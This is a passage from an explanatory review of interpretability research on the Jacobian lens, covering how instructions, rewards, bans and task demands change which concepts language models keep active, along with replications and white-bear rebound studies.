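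A list of words also leaves out how the concepts relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a single thought or to three separate ones. At some positions, the team could not make sense of the top words. They do not know whether these words reflect noise or concepts they failed to recognize, and they have not measured how often this happens.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) raises a more basic objection, to the averaging itself. According to its analysis, unimportant positions add noise to the average, and in practice the lens mostly captures the prediction of tokens that come soon, along with a few tokens at critical positions to which the output is especially sensitive. If so, a word's absence from the list is weak evidence that the model is not holding it. The objection weakens the results of the silent tasks less, because "orange" and "seven" were neither in the copied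 sentence nor about to follow it.

### Tests on other models

Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of language models, reviewed the work at Anthropic's invitation. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) also describes his replication with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. They made their lens from 25 texts and had what he calls "moderate success" reproducing the effect of instructions, though he gives no figures.

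In a replication on Qwen of a test that the team at Anthropic had run on Claude, the lens did not recover the intermediate steps of arithmetic problems. Nanda suspects that this was either because of a mistake in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model. In questions that required two steps of factual recall, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, perhaps because the questions were too easy. The evidence that models silently compute intermediate results is therefore considerably stronger for Claude than for Qwen.

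Qwen's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens that stand for whole phrases, so the lens can show those phrases. In ambiguous sentences, such as lines of poetry without context, the replication found tokens that mean "what does it mean" near the top of the lens's output. Nanda suspects that English-language models have similar representations that the lens cannot show because no single token expresses them.

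The method does not automatically work on every model. *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* describes a failed attempt on a much older and smaller model. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applied the lens to models that run the same layers repeatedly. The lens did not produce usable lists when it measured effects on the final state, as it would in a standard transformer, but it did when it measured effects on other states. Changing activations along the resulting directions altered the models' answers as predicted.

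A reader who commented on Nanda's review tested whether the lens could detect that Qwen2.5-7B was silently following a hint. The lens scored 0.746, against 0.690 for a method based only on which words appeared in the transcript. The difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance. Nanda expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses about a model than for confirming them.

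He was surprised that instructions changed the contents of the J-space at all, and especially that "think about" had a stronger effect than "don't think about". He has no great hypothesis about the mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues have not identified the mechanism either, although they think the results suggest some form of attentional selection.

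## Do rewards work like instructions?

In another version of the copying experiment, Lindsey replaced the instruction to think about something with a promise of reward or a threat of punishment for doing so. After the sentence to copy, the prompt continued, "If you think about aquariums while you write the sentence, you will be rewarded." The negative version ended with "punished" instead. Opus 4.1 represented the thinking word more strongly after the promise than after the threat, and the results were very similar to those for "think" and "don't think".

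Based on this similarity, Lindsey suggests that the mechanism is fairly general. But a model could also treat the promise of a reward as an indirect instruction, in which case the similarity would provide little evidence about rewards.

### Three pairs of incentives

Every incentive prompt used the same condition, that the model think about the word while it writes the sentence. Lindsey varied the consequence:

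- "you will be rewarded" or "you will be punished";
- "I will be happy" or "I will be sad";
- "I will donate to charity" or "I will donate to terrorist organizations".

He also ran all three pairs on the other Claude models and reports that the basic results held in every model, regardless of capability. He compared the strength of the representation layer by layer but did not quantify how closely incentives matched instructions, so modest differences between the two remain possible.

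The experiment also has no neutral consequence, such as "nothing will happen", so it is hard to tell whether the promise strengthens the trace, the threat weakens it, or both.

Later experiments on directed modulation do not show whether rewards also work like instructions in other developers' models. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, for example, did not offer their model a reward for imagining an object.

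### Mentioning the word without asking for anything

Perhaps the meaning of the prompt hardly matters, and attention heads simply copy less from a word that stands near "don't" or "punished". Lindsey tested this on Opus 4.1 with four more pairs of prompts. Each pair put the thinking word in an affirmative phrase and a negative one, but gave the model no reason to think about it:

- "There is such thing as aquariums" or "There is no such thing as aquariums", before the request to write the sentence;
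- "I often think about aquariums" or "I don't often think about aquariums", also before the request;
- the same remark after the sentence to copy, introduced by "For what it's worth";
- "If I think about aquariums while you write the sentence, you will be rewarded", or "punished".

The gap between the affirmative and negative versions was much smaller than with a direct instruction, or absent, so negative words near the concept are not enough to produce the full effect. The first two pairs are less informative because they also move the thinking word in front of the sentence, which could affect the gap. The other two pairs keep the original order.

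The last pair is the closest to the incentive experiment, since it only changes "you" to "I" in the condition. The model would receive the same reward, but for the user's thinking about aquariums, so nothing the model does can earn it. If a salience tag marked any words that appear together with a reward, this prompt should have worked about as well as the original. It didn't, so the model's response must depend on whose thinking earns the reward.

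This control has a weakness, because a promise to reward the model for the user's thoughts is strange and the model may not have interpreted it correctly. A clearer version might, for example, promise the model a reward if a colleague thinks about aquariums during a memory test.

### Two explanations of the match

On one reading, the model uses instructions, rewards and punishments to form a single estimate of what deserves attention. On the other, it treats the promise of a reward as a polite instruction, much as people understand "If you close the window, I'll be grateful" as a request, and the reward itself plays no part.

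The second reading is compatible with a salience tag, because the request could still work through one. But under that reading, the incentive experiment would be more evidence about instructions, and weaker evidence that the mechanism is general.

To see where the predictions differ, suppose that the shared estimate treats rewards in the simplest way, as an expected value:

$$a = p \times v$$

Here $v$ is the value of the promised outcome and $p$ is the probability that it will follow if the model thinks about the word. A one-in-ten chance of $1,000 would then count as much as a certain $100. Nobody has shown that a model computes this, and a shared estimate could follow some other rule, but it should depend on both $v$ and $p$.

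A promise of $1,000 should therefore produce a stronger trace than a promise of $1, unless the smaller sum already pushes the estimate to its maximum. If the model only detects a request, the amount should not matter. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested how tips affect the answers of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, using statements that ranged from "I won't tip by the way" to an offer of $1,000 for a perfect response. Researchers could use the same amounts in the copying prompt. A large sum may also make a request sound more urgent, so they would need to vary the urgency separately, without mentioning money.

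On the first reading, rewards to third parties should matter if the model values the outcome for whoever receives it. On the second, only the user's apparent wishes should matter. Lindsey's donation prompts do not separate the two readings, because a user who offers to give to charity probably wants the model to earn the donation. A better test would keep the user's wishes fixed by having the user say in every trial that they would rather the model did not think about aquariums, and add in half of the trials that a charity will receive money if the model thinks about them anyway. The donation should strengthen the trace if the model weighs the benefit to the charity, and make little difference if it follows the user's wishes.

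The readings also imply different results when the model has reason to doubt that it will get the reward. Doubt lowers $p$, so it should weaken the trace if the model estimates the value of the outcome. If the model instead treats the offer as a polite request, the trace should stay just as strong as long as the user still seems to want the model to comply.

The original prompt already gives a model some reason to doubt the promise, because it does not specify the reward and an ordinary user could not check whether the model had thought about aquariums. A model that took this into account should have responded less to the promise than to a direct instruction. The two had closely matching effects, which fits the polite-instruction reading slightly better, although a model might also take the promise at face value. On the first reading, it would be something of a coincidence for an unspecified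 reward to have the same effect as an instruction, unless both pushed the estimate to its limit.

### Do tips and threats improve a model's answers?

Most studies of incentives in prompts measure answer quality, which may stay the same even if the incentive changes what a model represents. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, including adding numbers, counting the zeros in a table and solving small Sudoku puzzles. Each model attempted every task 20 times per prompt.

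The models answered 68.6 per cent of the problems correctly when the prompt promised them $0.50 per correct answer, and 68.1 per cent when it said there was no payment. The difference, about 18 of 3,680 answers, was not statistically significant. When the prompt also told the models that they were human participants, accuracy was 68.6 per cent with and without payment. The models had plenty of room to improve on some tasks, since they solved only 25 per cent of the Sudokus with a neutral prompt.

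Belotti and colleagues' explanation for this is too strong. They argue that a model has no effort to adjust because every query triggers the same fixed process, however it is worded. But wording does change a model's activations, as the copying experiment shows, and models that reason before answering can reason for longer. Belotti and colleagues limited each response to 2,048 tokens, including the reasoning, which left less room for the wording to lengthen it.

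If a promised reward works like a polite instruction, there is a simpler explanation. All their prompts already told the models to solve the tasks as accurately as possible, so offering payment for correct answers added no new instruction. But in Lindsey's prompt, the incentive was the only reason to think about aquariums. A promise could therefore change what a model represents without making its answers more accurate.

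Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, offered five somewhat older models $1,000 for completing a task. In one experiment, they gave a model a choice of two tasks and attached an incentive to one of them. Both the money and a threat of punishment made the models more likely to choose that task. In Lindsey's experiment, a threat had the opposite effect on how much the model thought about a word, because the model was threatened with punishment for thinking about it. Models seem to respond to what a threat is meant to make them do, rather than just to its unpleasantness.

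Once a model had started a task, the incentives had mixed effects. Nahum and colleagues had another language model grade each answer on seven qualities, including effort and attention to detail. Some incentives raised some models' scores, more often for effort than for overall performance. Telling a model that its effort would make no difference lowered both more reliably than the incentives raised them. In every model except Llama 3.1 8B, the threat of losing money raised effort and performance more than the promise of gaining it.

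This asymmetry may count against the idea that rewards work like polite instructions, since a gain and an equivalent loss encourage the same behavior. But a threatened loss may sound more insistent. Models also learn from text about people, who often respond more strongly to losses. The grades measure only the finished answer, so they don't show whether the model attended more to any part of the prompt.

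Promised praise can also work as a description of the answer the user wants. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the same math problems with a promise of praise either for hedging when uncertain or for confident, concise answers. The model hedged in 12.5 to 17 per cent of its answers when the prompt favored caution and in 4 per cent when it favored confidence. With more reasoning allowed, it solved 19 of 24 problems with the cautious prompt and 16 with the confident one, a difference that could easily be chance. With less reasoning, it solved 15 with either prompt. The change in style is what one would expect if the model treated the promised praise as an instruction about how to answer.

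### Do models represent rewards and stakes?

A shared estimate of what deserves attention would need some internal representation of how good or bad an outcome is. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) looked for one in Google's Gemma-2-9B-it. They had the model play a game in which it chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In some prompts, they told it that choosing 3 would also cause it pain, and in others that choosing 2 would give it pleasure. They described the intensity of the feeling either in words or on a scale from 0 to 10.

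The model reliably chose 3 when the prompt mentioned no feelings, but almost never when 3 came with pain. Bianco and Shiller fitted classifiers that could tell pain from pleasure in the model's activations, starting in the earliest layers, and could also estimate the intensity of either. However, they tested the classifiers on the same prompts they had fitted them to, and the wording of the prompts was enough to distinguish many of the cases. The results therefore show that this information is accessible in the activations for these prompts, but are weak evidence that the model has a general scale of value.

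The steering experiment is more informative. Bianco and Shiller steered the model along the difference between its average activations for pleasure and for pain. This shifted its preference between 2 and 3, most strongly when they changed the output of the attention heads in layer 14. So the model can use a representation of pain and pleasure to make a choice. But this steering changed what the heads had already copied, so it does not show that pain or pleasure affects where they attend, as a salience tag would have to.

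Research on "reward" inside models often doesn't address whether rewards work like instructions. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for entries of the residual stream that predict whether a model will eventually answer correctly. Fewer than 1 per cent of the entries were enough to predict this. Setting the most predictive 1 per cent to zero in a single early layer reduced a Qwen model's accuracy on math problems from 75 per cent to an average of 20 per cent, while removing random entries had almost no effect. Xu and colleagues caution that they may have picked out entries with unusually large values, which could matter for reasons unrelated to predicting correctness.

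The reward in the study is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It estimates success, and a prompt that promises money does not necessarily change it. One could test this by comparing the same entries with and without a promised payment.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained classifiers to recognize high-stakes conversations from the residual stream of Llama-3.3-70B. One of them, called an "attention probe", learns to weight some tokens more than others. These weights belong to the classifier and do not measure the attention of the model's own heads. Such a classifier could still help test the first reading by showing whether promising a larger reward also changes how the model represents the stakes.

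### Choosing again after a happy or sad outcome

Gurnee and colleagues give an example in which an outcome changes what a model holds in its J-space. They showed a Claude model a history of choices between A and B that ended with A, and told it that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad. They instructed it to consider whether to repeat or switch its choice, and then answer with a single letter.

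At the end of the prompt, the J-lens showed words such as "repeat" and "continuation" after the happy outcome, and "switch" and "change" after the sad one. Both prompts named both strategies, so the model must have selected one of them. It then chose A after the happy outcome and B after the sad one. Swapping the J-lens vectors for the two strategies reversed both choices.

The experiment shows that an outcome can influence a decision through the J-space, but it concerns choosing a strategy rather than keeping attention on a concept. The model needed "repeat" or "switch" for the next token it wrote, and it had no unrelated sentence to copy in the meantime. The outcome had already happened and did not depend on what the model was thinking about. The swap came after the model had worked out what to do, so it does not show how "happy" or "sad" led to the strategy.

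A similar step could explain the match between rewards and instructions. A model might first infer from the promise that it should think about aquariums, then do so as it would if instructed. Applying the J-lens at the end of the incentive prompt, before the model starts copying, could reveal this step. If words such as "think" and "focus" appear there after a promise, and swapping them for words such as "ignore" removes the later trace of aquariums, the reward probably works by leading the model to infer an instruction.

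## Does mentioning, ignoring or forbidding a concept change how active it is?

A prompt that merely mentions a concept puts it in a Claude model's J-space almost as often as an instruction to focus on it does. This result comes from an appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The models copied an unrelated sentence while Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to look for the concept, after one of four kinds of prompt:

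- focus, such as "concentrate on X while you write";
- mention, which names X somewhere but gives no instruction about it;
- ignore, such as "X is irrelevant to this task";
- don't think, such as "whatever you do, do not think about X".

Each kind of prompt had five to eight versions. In the category and arithmetic tasks, just mentioning the target put it at the top of the lens's list on most trials, and telling the model to focus on it raised that rate only modestly. Telling the model not to think about the target produced about the same rate as mentioning it. Calling the target irrelevant produced a much lower rate than mentioning it in every model, though still above the near-zero rate for prompts that left the target out.

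The character-counting task did not follow this pattern. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that it is harder to do and harder to describe, since they asked for a count directly in some wordings and only hinted at one in others.

### Is it the instruction or the word?

Unlike a prompt that leaves the concept out, a focus prompt contains the word and tells the model what to do with it. Mention prompts separate the word from the instruction, and most of the effect comes from the word. Lindsey's simpler idea, that some heads copy a bit of every earlier word, would explain the word's effect without a circuit that estimates what is worth attending to.

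Indiscriminate copying cannot explain the "irrelevant" result, though. Those prompts also name the concept, so such heads should copy about as much of it. Some part of the model must therefore respond to what the prompt says about the concept. In this experiment, instructions mostly reduced a concept's activity rather than increasing it.

This suggests a variation on Lindsey's hypothesis. A model may treat everything in a short prompt as relevant by default and mark only the exceptions, so a salience tag would mainly mark what attention heads should ignore. Forbidding a concept would then have little effect on how active it is, because the concept is still relevant to the task when the model has to avoid it.

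However, relevance alone does not explain Lindsey's results with incentives. Threatening to punish the model for thinking about aquariums makes them as relevant as promising a reward does, but the trace was weaker after the threat. Either the model also responds to whether the user wants it to think about aquariums, or the two experiments measured different things.

### Why did Lindsey find a clear gap?

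Lindsey found a clear gap between "think" and "don't think", but the lens study found a small one. The scoring probably explains part of the disagreement, since Lindsey averaged over tokens and the lens study only required the concept to reach the top once.

Suppose the concept has a probability $p$ of reaching the top at each of $n$ tokens, and that the tokens are independent. The probability that the trial counts as a success is then

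$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With ten tokens, the success rate is 97 per cent when $p$ is 0.30 and 80 per cent when $p$ is 0.15. Halving $p$ would halve an average over tokens, but it lowers the success rate by only about a sixth. The rate drops to 40 per cent only when $p$ falls to 0.05. The distortion is probably smaller for real tokens because they are not independent, and a concept that is strong at one token is often strong at the next. But the count still hides differences between conditions in which the concept is usually strong at one or more tokens.

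Another experiment in the same paper shows how easily this happens. The researchers told models to think, or not to think, about each of 40 concepts while copying a sentence. Under both instructions, the concept reached the top five at some token in nearly every trial, so a count like this could not have detected the gap Lindsey found, even if it was present.

The same problem affects the comparison between focus and mention. An instruction to focus may strengthen a concept at many tokens without changing whether it reaches the top at at least one of them. Averaging the concept's lens score over the sentence in all four conditions would show how much the instruction adds. The low rate for "irrelevant" is more convincing because it is low even under such a generous criterion.

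Differences in wording and models may also contribute. "Whatever you do, do not think about X" is more emphatic than Lindsey's "Don't think about aquariums", and emphasis could make the concept more prominent. The lens study used newer models, and Lindsey found smaller gaps in more capable ones. His control prompts don't resolve the question because he reported the gap between affirmative and negative mentions, not the difference between a mention and an instruction.

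The lens study is harder to reconcile with the experiment by Kowalski and colleagues, in which a forbidden concept was about as easy to detect as one the prompt never mentioned. Applying both measures to one model would show whether the disagreement comes from the models or the measures.

### White bears in people

In 1987, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and three colleagues asked students to try not to think of a white bear while saying aloud whatever came to mind, and to ring a bell whenever they thought of one. The students kept ringing the bell, and when the researchers later told them to think of a white bear, they did so more often than students who had been free to think of one from the start.

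Psychologists call this later increase a rebound. Wegner proposed that suppressing a thought requires a mental process that checks for it, and that this checking keeps the thought accessible. He predicted that suppression would backfire more when people were distracted, because distraction interferes with the effort to think of something else but not with the checking.

The prompt "Do not think about a white bear" contains the words "white bear", so a language model's concept of a white bear will be more active than after a prompt that never names it, whatever effect the ban has. This increase is easily mistaken for a rebound. In a true rebound, forbidding a concept would leave it more active than mentioning it does. Gurnee and colleagues compare their results to the white bear effect because instructions to ignore or avoid a concept made it more active than no instruction did. They found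 no rebound by this stricter standard, since the concept was about as active when forbidden as when mentioned.

### Do models show a true rebound?

Of the two studies named after the white bear, only Ramnauth and Scassellati's compares forbidding a concept with mentioning it. They used 17 concepts and 136 requests, such as "Describe an arctic environment." They left each request unchanged or added an instruction to include the concept, not to mention it, or not to mention something unrelated, such as flowers. Another version forbade the concept by description ("a large white mammal living in arctic regions") rather than by name. They applied their classifiers, which score from 0 to 1 how strongly the activations indicate the concept.

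In Llama-3.1-8B, a direct ban scored slightly lower than a mention in most layers. At layer 12, for example, the scores at the concept's own tokens were 0.90 for a mention, 0.83 for a ban and 0.14 when the prompt left the concept out. The indirect ban produced the same order in all three models they tested, averaged over layers:

| Model | Concept absent | Indirect ban | Mention |
|---|---|---|---|
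| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that a forbidden concept persists but does not rebound. However, their "mention" prompt, "Include white bear in the description", tells the model to write about the bear, so it is closer to the focus prompts in the lens study than to a bare mention. A ban could score lower than this prompt and still score higher than a bare mention. The lens study, which did use bare mentions, makes that less likely, at least for Claude models.

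The one large exception came when the classifiers read only the last token. At layer 3, the ban scored 0.67 and the mention scored 0.37, slightly less than when the concept was absent. Word order may explain this. In their example, the ban ends with "white bear", while the mention continues with "in the description", so its last token is further from the concept. Rewording the ban as "Do not include white bear in the description" would remove that difference.

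The classifiers' input also includes the prompt, which contains the concept's name or description, so part of their score may come from the model processing those words. Lindsey's measurements are a better test of whether a concept persists, because he took them while the model was writing something else.

Ramnauth and Scassellati report that forbidden concepts also influenced what the models wrote. Texts written under a ban were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than texts written without one, with an average similarity of 0.285 against 0.273. But texts written under a ban on something unrelated were closer still to that concept, at 0.297, so the increase may have more to do with bans in general than with the forbidden concept. The comparison is not quite even, because the researchers excluded answers that named the concept when it was forbidden but kept such answers in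 the other conditions.

### What happens after a distraction?

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) looked for a rebound in how likely models were to write a forbidden word. The researchers tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to two models with 20 billion parameters, on about 5,000 prompts. One prompt begins "Write about animals on a farm. Do not mention sheep." They followed the instruction with up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text, then measured the probability that the next word would be the forbidden one.

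They ranked the distractions from shortest to longest for each model, on a scale $\ell$ from 0 to 1, and compared each probability with the average after the longest 5 per cent:

$$\Delta(\ell) = \log_2 p(\text{sheep} \mid \ell) - \operatorname{mean}_{\ell' \ge 0.95} \log_2 p(\text{sheep} \mid \ell')$$

A $\Delta$ of 1 means the forbidden word is twice as likely as after a very long distraction, and a $\Delta$ of 3 means it is eight times as likely. Mann and colleagues count any positive value as a rebound. They found a rebound in most models, though GPT-OSS-20B showed little or none. The rebound was typically strongest when the distracting text was related to the topic and weakest when the text was repetitive.

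This does not establish a true rebound, because a model may be more likely to write a word it has just read, whether or not the prompt forbade it. The researchers treat the word's probability after a long distraction as its natural probability, assuming that the ban has worn off, but the effect of mentioning "sheep" has worn off by then too. Their second measure compares the ban with a neutral prompt that leaves out the whole instruction, including the forbidden word. They would need a third prompt that mentions the word without forbidding it, such as "One farm animal is the sheep", followed by the same distractions.

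In the detailed results, the rebound mostly weakens with longer distractions, although according to the abstract it intensifies, as Wegner's theory would predict. In 26 of the 27 combinations of model and type of distraction, the rebound had fallen to half its peak within the first quarter of the scale. This is what one would expect if the rebound came from having just read the word.

To find which attention heads caused the rebound, Mann and colleagues disabled each of the more than 1,000 heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one at a time. About 27 per cent of the heads made the forbidden word more likely and 30 per cent made it less likely, but most of these effects were tiny. Typically, 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80 per cent of the rebound. The strongest suppressing heads were around layers 8 to 13, and the strongest amplifying heads around layers 12 to 17.

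These heads affect what the model writes, but they may have little to do with how strongly it represents a concept while writing something else. It is unclear whether the amplifying heads respond to the ban or copy any word that appeared recently. Disabling them when the prompt mentions a word without banning it would help show which.

### Does a successful ban draw attention away from the word?

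If a ban worked by tagging a word so that attention heads avoid it, models should attend less to the forbidden word when they obey than when they fail. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) provides a rough test of this. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 2,500 questions with one-word answers, such as what the capital of France is, with and without an instruction not to use the expected word. When the model always chose its most likely token, it used the forbidden word in 624 cases.

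On questions where the model strongly favored the forbidden answer, the forbidden word received about 1.1 per cent of the attention when the model broke the ban and 1.2 per cent when it obeyed. Rana averaged over heads and measured only the position just before the answer, so the measurement could have missed differences in a few heads or information that the model had moved earlier. Still, the result does not support the idea that successful bans work by broadly redirecting attention.

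Successes and failures diverged in the last six of the model's 28 layers. Rana split the forbidden word's final score into contributions from each layer's attention and feed-forward network. At the last layer, attention lowered the score by 1.2 when the model obeyed and by 0.8 when it failed. The feed-forward network raised the score by 9.7 when the model obeyed and by 12.4 when it failed, so it contributed most of the difference. Attention in earlier layers could still have caused that difference by changing what the feed-forward network received.

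The ban raised the probability of the forbidden word in 27 per cent of failures and 13 per cent of successes. Overall, this happened in only about one question in six, even though the ban introduced a word that the question alone did not contain. Part of the difference between the two groups is unavoidable, as Rana notes, because a case counts as a failure only if the forbidden word ends up with a high probability. Testing for a true rebound would again require comparing the ban with a bare mention of the word.

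### Models may need a concept in order to avoid it

A forbidden concept that stays active could be a sign of poor control, or it could help the model avoid the concept, if the model uses it to check what it is about to write. Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test with sentences that imply a concept without naming it, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country the sentence described or a different one.

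They kept the 63 items on which the model gave the implied concept a probability of at least 85 per cent when it had to name the concept and at most 15 per cent when it had to avoid it. Then they removed the concept's J-lens vector from the activations in either the early part (38 to 54 per cent of the model's depth) or the late part (75 to 92 per cent) of the range of layers where the lens works well.

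Removing the vector in the late layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks, as expected if those layers prepare the answer. Removing it in the early layers barely affected naming but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. The early representation seems to help the model suppress the word. The model can evidently still name the country using information the researchers did not remove, which may lie outside the J-space.

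Because the researchers selected items with few failures, almost any disturbance could have increased the number of failures. To check this, they suppressed the vector of another concept from the same category, with a change of the same size, and failures rose only slightly. But the fivefold increase started from a low rate, so the model may still have avoided the concept most of the time.

In the experiment, the model had to avoid a word in its answer. A model told not to think about aquariums while copying a sentence has no such answer to check, but it may still keep the concept active if the same mechanism responds to any prohibition. An instruction that calls aquariums irrelevant gives the model nothing to check, which would explain why it lowers the concept's activity more than a ban does. One could test this by telling the model not to mention a concept in a longer text, removing the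 early J-lens vector after that instruction, and seeing whether the model mentions the concept more often.

### "Damn"

Gurnee and colleagues told a model not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while it copied a sentence. In the post-trained model, which had been further trained to act as an assistant, the lens showed "bridge" and also "damn". In the base model, from before that training, the lens showed "Golden" and general words such as "thinking".

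They repeated this for the 40 concepts mentioned above (30 famous names and 10 common nouns) and counted the trials in which certain words reached the top five at any copied token. When the instruction was not to think about the concept, words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93 per cent of the post-trained model's trials and "damn" in 82 per cent, compared with 17 and 30 per cent for the base model. Neither appeared in either model when the instruction was to think about the concept.

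Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret these words as a sign that the post-trained model monitors its own thinking and detects that it has failed. They caution that they have not shown that the failure causes the words, because the instruction alone might. "Don't think of a white bear" is a familiar example of an instruction that people fail to follow, so a model could associate it with failure before failing.

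Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the forbidden concept appeared in nearly every trial, leaving hardly any trials without it for comparison. Researchers could create such trials by removing the concept's J-lens vector while the model copies the sentence. If "damn" and "fail" still appeared, they would be responses to the instruction. If they disappeared along with "bridge", but remained when an unrelated word's vector was removed, the model would more plausibly be reacting to the forbidden thought.

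## What does a model keep active when no instruction names a concept?

If Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to say when the events in a passage took place, the word "past" appears in its J-space while it is still reading the passage. It can continue the same passage in the past tense without the word becoming prominent there. Neither prompt tells the model to think about the past. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes several similar experiments, in which the task affects which concepts the model keeps active.

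### Using a property without naming it

Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a short passage with one of two questions before it, so that the question could affect how the model read the passage. One question asked for the next word of the passage. To answer it well, the model had to follow some property of the text, such as its tense, but did not have to name it. The other question asked for the property itself. The team applied the Jacobian lens to every token of the passage and counted the tokens at which the property's name reached the lens's top ten.

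One passage led up to an adjective. When prompted to predict the next word, the model produced "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" reached the top ten anywhere in the passage. When prompted for the next word's part of speech instead, it produced "adjective", and related words appeared at three tokens.

The team found the same pattern for tense and for four other properties: British or American spelling, formality, tone, and whether an upcoming clause was singular or plural. When the model only had to predict a word, the property's name appeared at few or no tokens. The model's predictions still always fit the property (it continued the passage in British spelling with "colour", for example), so it was evidently using the information even then.

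In the copying experiment, attention heads could copy "aquariums" from the prompt. Here the prompt doesn't contain "adjective", so the model must have produced the label from its own processing of the passage. The phrase "part of speech" in the question may have helped by priming grammar terms. If priming alone explained the result, "noun" and "verb" should become about as prominent as "adjective".

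A more serious problem is that the lens lists words the model is likely to output, and the second question requires it to output "adjective" a moment later. The label could appear because the model is already preparing its answer, which would make the result much less surprising.

### Keeping track of a line's length

The second experiment partly avoids this problem. Gurnee and colleagues used 11 passages with line breaks at a roughly constant width. To continue such a passage, a model has to keep track of how long each line is. The team compared this task with two others: stating the number of characters, and giving only the first letter of that number. They also swapped the J-lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. In one passage, the results were as follows:

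| Task | Model's answer | Tokens with numbers in the top three | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | Breaks the line at about the right column | 0 | Unchanged |
| State the number | 46 | 20 | 65 |
| Give its first letter | F | More than 20 | S |

Across the 11 passages, numbers were almost absent from the model's active concepts when it continued the text, and most common when it had to give the first letter. It never wrote a number in the first-letter task, so it needed the numbers for a further step and was not simply preparing to write them.

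The unchanged line breaks are weaker evidence, because the swap had almost nothing to change when the J-space contained no numbers. In a better test, the team gave the model eight passages, including one in Spanish, and swapped the vectors for "Spanish" and "French". The model then said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo, instead of Gabriel García Márquez, as a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in Spanish, and could still tell when the team had inserted a French sentence. "Spanish" had been in the J-space during all these tasks, so the model seems to write Spanish without relying on that label.

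The name of the language appeared in the J-space about as often when the model had no use for it as when it did, so task demands do not control everything that enters it. Some properties may become verbalizable by default, and others, like the length of a line, only when a task requires them.

The two questions in the first experiment are about different properties of the same tokens. A single salience tag that only made a token more or less prominent could not distinguish between the two questions. The question would also have to influence what the attention heads copy or what the feed-forward networks compute at each token.

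### How many things fit in the J-space?

By one estimate, about 25 J-lens vectors are active at a typical position, but several of them could belong to one idea. For example, after the model had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the lens also showed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean", most of which did not appear in the list.

To count ideas more directly, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words and applied the lens at each comma. They counted a word as present if it reached the top 25 at any layer in the range where the lens works well. When the words were unrelated, about six of the words read so far were present at any given comma. This number stayed the same as the list went on because older words dropped out. Only one or two words were present at a single layer, so the model seems to hold different words at different depths.

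When all 80 words came from one category, nearly all of them were present after the model had read only the first few. Since the model could not have been remembering words it had not read, Gurnee and colleagues conclude that it was representing the category, which the lens displays as a collection of its members.

They then changed the category partway through the list. After eight animals and one color, the lens showed mostly colors. In longer lists of four 20-word blocks, each category stayed present throughout its block and disappeared within a few words of the next block starting. Individual words could remain long after the model had read them if the category stayed the same. Old content seems to disappear because new content displaces it, not just because time passes.

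Part of this displacement could come from the measure. A top 25 has only 25 places, so a rise in color words pushes animal words out even if the animals are represented as strongly as before. A shortage of places is a less convincing explanation for the limit of six unrelated words, because the range contains 14 of the layers the team sampled and so offers up to 350 places, although each word also brings in related words that occupy some of them. Measuring how far the activation extends along the vector for "shark" before and after the first color would show whether the model had dropped the sharks or only added colors.

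### Two silent tasks at once

If the J-space has limited room, two things a model tries to hold at once should compete for it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by adding a second task to the copying experiment. In some prompts, they told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits and farm animals. In others, they told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while working out 3² − 2.

With two concepts, fruit and animal words alternated in the list at "ook", the fragment of "crookedly" from the earlier experiment. Neither kind of word appeared at "on". With a concept and a calculation, fruit words appeared at "ook" and the result of the calculation appeared at "on".

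To see how general this was, the team measured how often the second task also reached the top ten at tokens where the first task had. For comparison, they repeated the measurement using the second task's results from a separate prompt that gave the model only that task. This gives the overlap to expect if the tasks do not affect each other.

| Pair of tasks | Observed overlap | Expected overlap |
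|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 46 per cent | 53 per cent |
| A concept and a calculation | 9 per cent | 29 per cent |

Two concepts shared tokens about as often as expected by chance, but a concept and a calculation did so less than a third as often as expected. The limited space in the top ten cannot easily explain the difference, because two concepts also had to fit within it.

Performance on the calculation also fell more overall. The answer reached the top five at some point in the sentence in 95 per cent of trials when the calculation was the only task, and in 72 per cent when the model also had to hold a concept. As in the earlier experiments, counting a single appearance as a success may hide part of the drop.

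Competition for weight within an attention head would presumably also affect two concepts, unless separate heads copied each one. The results fit better with a limit on computation. For example, working out an answer may occupy layers that would otherwise represent the fruits.

### Is this like human attention?

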